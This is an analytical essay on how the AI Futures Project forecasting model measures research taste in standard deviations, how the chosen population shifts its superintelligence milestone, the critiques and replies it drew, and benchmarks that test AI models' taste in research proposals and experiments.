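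On a normal curve, only one researcher in 1.4 × 10^20 is above 9.3 SD. To define such a value, AI Futures Project imagines drawing researchers without limit from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths. An AI's percentile among these researchers determines its position in SDs. If each Earth had one such company with 1,000 researchers, finding one person above 9.3 SD would take about 10^17 Earths. The definition is consistent, but it has the same weakness as a Math-IQ above 195, because the percentile can only be calculated from the assumed curve.

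The best human researcher, however, comes from the real company. The milestone therefore depends on how many researchers the company has.

| Best person is the best of | SDs above the median | Taste | Milestone (SD) | Taste at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 24 |
| About 1,000 (the model's 99.9th percentile) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 50 |
| 10,000 researchers | 3.9 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 130 |
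| 8 billion people | 6.4 | 15 | 19.2 | 3,300 |

Taking the best of eight billion people makes the best person about four times as good, but it makes the milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher about 65 times as demanding, because the milestone triples the best person's SDs, which cubes their taste. If a company hires one person 0.5 SD better than its previous best, the AI has to be 1.5 SD better than it did before the hire, with nearly twice the taste.

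The last row also applies the median and spread of a company's researchers to everyone alive. AI Futures Project avoids this mistake by defining the milestone in terms of the company's own researchers.

For ASI, it uses everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, assuming they all had professional training in the task. A footnote explains that without a standard population, the requirement could vary greatly with the size and competence of each profession. The best person in a field of 100 would be only 2.5 SD above the field's median, however hard the work was. But nobody has trained all the SAT takers in every profession, so their median and their best are also hypothetical.

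The choice of population can greatly change a forecast. With the model's median settings, going from the company's best researcher to a superintelligent one takes about 15 doublings of effective compute, a 40,000-fold increase. If the starting point is the best of eight billion people, the same step takes about 31 doublings, a three-billion-fold increase. These figures leave out the model's limits on taste, which slow its growth at very high levels.

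### Why the figure of 3.7 matters

The ratio between the best and the median researcher also affects whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over research. In the model, software efficiency grows at a percentage rate proportional to taste multiplied by the rate at which the company runs experiments, and divided by S^β. S is the software's efficiency, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If coding and computing stay fixed and only taste improves:

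1. A doubling of S also doubles effective compute. Taste rises by a factor of 2^m, but further progress becomes 2^β times as hard.
2. The rate of progress therefore changes by a factor of 2^(m − β) each time S doubles.
3. Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of S. Over that stretch, the rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

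With AI Futures Project's median values, m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. If m were larger than β, each doubling would take less time than the last. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it occurred in 38 per cent of its simulations.

A higher ratio between the best and the median researcher makes each SD worth more, which raises m. The next table changes only this ratio and keeps the other parameters at their median values, including how many SDs AI gains per doubling of effective compute.

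| Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | m | Time for each doubling of taste | Taste at the 9.3 SD milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.174 | 76% longer than the last | 16 |
| 3.7 | 0.248 | 21% longer | 50 |
| 5.3 | 0.316 | About the same | 150 |
| 6.25 | 0.347 | 6% shorter | 240 |

The forecast changes from slowing down to speeding up at a ratio of about 5.3. Distinguishing a ratio of 3.7 from one of 5.3 would require good data on the best researcher in a thousand, and little exists. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

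An earlier survey of researchers at AI companies, done for *AI 2027*, suggests a higher ratio. By one reading, which Davidson adopted in his calculation, a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. In the model, pace depends on taste, so 6.25 is comparable to the 3.7. But the survey figure is based on opinions, and "top" may not mean one in a thousand.

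Progress can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies also keep adding computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, uses it to estimate a 26 per cent chance that ASI will arrive within a year of full coding automation and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent to allow for things the model leaves out, such as automated hardware research.

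Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, examined which assumptions most affect the model's results. He found that the time from automated coding to ASI is most sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. The ratio of 3.7 is one of several other parameters that could extend that time beyond six and a half years.

### Kwa's objections and Lifland's replies

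Kwa questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially with standard deviations. He said he had no idea whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better.

Lifland replied that the model's limits on taste make growth slower than exponential in practice, but exponential growth is a good approximation around the human range. He cited a survey of 12 people, which he said to take "with a huge grain of salt". It compared the rise in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the rise per SD from the median to the top. The ratio should be 1 if growth is exponential. The median answer gave 1.01 when the top was the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it was the best of 100.

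These ratios are both close to 1, but the difference between them matters at 9.3 SD. Suppose that they describe the growth of the logarithm of taste, that this growth keeps changing at a steady rate, and that the 99.9th percentile stays at 3.7. A superintelligent AI researcher would then have a taste of about 60 by the first ratio and about 20 by the second, so the same 12 answers can support either figure. Kwa asked about a level three times as far from the median as the best human, but Lifland's reply defends the curve only within the human range.

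One argument for slower growth is that taste would have a ceiling if it consisted only of choosing from a fixed list of ideas, since nobody can do better than always picking the best one. By the selection formula for normally distributed quality, a researcher whose judgements correlate at 0.3 with true quality already gets 30 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, so perfect judgement would increase that gain only 3.3 times. An AI could have 50 times the taste only if it also thought of much better ideas or if the value of ideas had a heavy tail. Davidson's suggestion that the most intelligent researcher finds ideas nobody else could reach is an argument for faster growth.

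A commenter on Kwa's summary objected to treating taste as a general quantity. The commenter argued that taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and that it loses value as research moves into areas where those rules no longer apply. If so, an AI with much better taste than people would need a steady supply of new experimental results, not just effective compute, to keep its lead.

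Kwa also objected to averaging researchers' taste. If three researchers in a thousand each have a taste of 3.7, they contribute only about 0.011 to the company's mean of 1.09. He thought the best researchers probably add much more, because they can set the research directions that others follow.

Lifland said the simplest solution would be to replace the mean with another way of combining researchers, which the developers had planned but not finished in time. A more realistic model would have to track how much computing power each person and AI gets for experiments, which he thought would be complicated. He said the model also leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

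The *AI 2027* survey gives some support to Kwa. By the same reading, a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 2.5 times as fast as a real company and 6.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. This implies that the real company is 2.5 times as fast as the median one, whereas the AI Futures Model's average makes it only 1.09 times as good. But 6.25 is exactly 2.5 squared, so one of the survey figures may have been calculated from the other.

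If the best people already guide everyone else, AI that matches them adds less. In the model, replacing every researcher with one as good as the best multiplies the company's taste by 3.4, from 1.09 to 3.7. If the best person's judgement determined half of the company's taste, it would start at about 2.4 and be multiplied by only 1.5. The gain from exceeding the best person would stay the same.

Forecasters can also leave research taste out of their models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calculates research progress from human labour, computing and the share of tasks that AI can do. This avoids estimating how good the best researcher is, but the model's equations have no term for an AI choosing better experiments than people do.

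### Testing taste on proposals and papers

An early test, TastyBench (2025), used citations as a measure of good research. It collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, and kept 38 that proposed methods for improving mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. AI models then compared descriptions of the papers' main ideas in pairs and chose the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting the ranking.

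The creators used a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste. Gemini reached that correlation when it could read each paper's introduction and methods. The creators concluded that the models' taste was not superhuman but declined to call it clearly worse than people's. Citations also reward fashionable topics, and every paper had at least 20 citations, so the sample excluded the failures that good taste should avoid.

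*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

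To estimate human accuracy, they compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The experts agreed 77 per cent of the time. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing.

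Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between AI and experts may therefore come from a correctable bias.

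Before discussion and filtering, the experts agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. If scores are normally distributed, this implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If their errors are also independent, each researcher's scores correlate at about 0.3 with the quality they are all trying to judge. AI had already filtered the proposals several times, which probably made them harder to tell apart. Even so, such weak agreement makes it hard to identify the researcher with the best taste, let alone to show that this person's taste is 3.7 times the median.

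A test based on agreement with experts also can't detect taste far better than theirs, because an AI would lose marks for recognising a good proposal that all ten researchers had underrated.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the agents' proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Because papers by different people resemble one another only partly, they used that degree of resemblance as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26 per cent of that level for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

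An outstanding idea might resemble nobody else's, so resemblance to other researchers is an imperfect measure of taste. But when experts reviewed a sample without knowing the source, the AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed, though it doesn't rule out a few exceptional ones.

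### Testing taste on experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research, which includes deciding which experiments to run and which ideas to try next. The company tested Claude models on these decisions using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. The models suggested a next step based on the work up to that point, and another Claude, given the session's outcome, chose between the AI's suggestion and the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

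The test favours AI because it uses moments when people went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers went wrong in a tenth of all decisions and made strong choices in the rest, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better than the researcher's choice about 24 per cent of the time. An AI at that level could still be useful if it could tell when a researcher was about to go wrong.

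In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, propose small experiments based on seven recent papers. The models ranked their proposals and predicted the results, and AI agents carried out nearly all of the 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would, but there was no evidence that they did better than the proposal each model had written first.

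So the models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing between them. They also repeated one another. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all began with the same check of a mathematical argument. Because the judges were also AI models, Kanke's results don't show how these systems would rank among human researchers.

The AI Futures Model does not require AI to have excellent taste already. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its developers, chose settings under which AI reaches the taste of the median researcher at an AI company around May 2030. Results below expert level in 2026 are consistent with that forecast, but they don't show how many SDs below the median researcher AI is or how quickly its taste is improving. AI Futures Project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various other measures.

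*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to measuring the quantity used in the model. It defines experimental taste so that a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the serial computing for experiments has twice the expert's taste. Like the 3.7, this is a ratio with a true zero. In each of the eight tasks, the AI being tested designs experiments for a fixed problem and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. This separates taste from coding, but it doesn't test how well the AI chooses problems.

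Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI models' final scores relative to the expert's had doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. That trend doesn't account for how much computing the AI models used, so it can't replace the forecasting model's estimate of how quickly taste improves.

The expert standard for each task was the best attempt among at least two of the 24 experts. If each expert did one task, an average of three attempted each, and the best of three should be about 0.85 SD above the median expert. On the AI Futures curve, that corresponds to a taste of about 1.4, well below 3.7. Even if all 24 had attempted every task, the best of them should be only about 1.9 SD above the median, so estimating the taste of the best researcher in a thousand would still require extrapolation.
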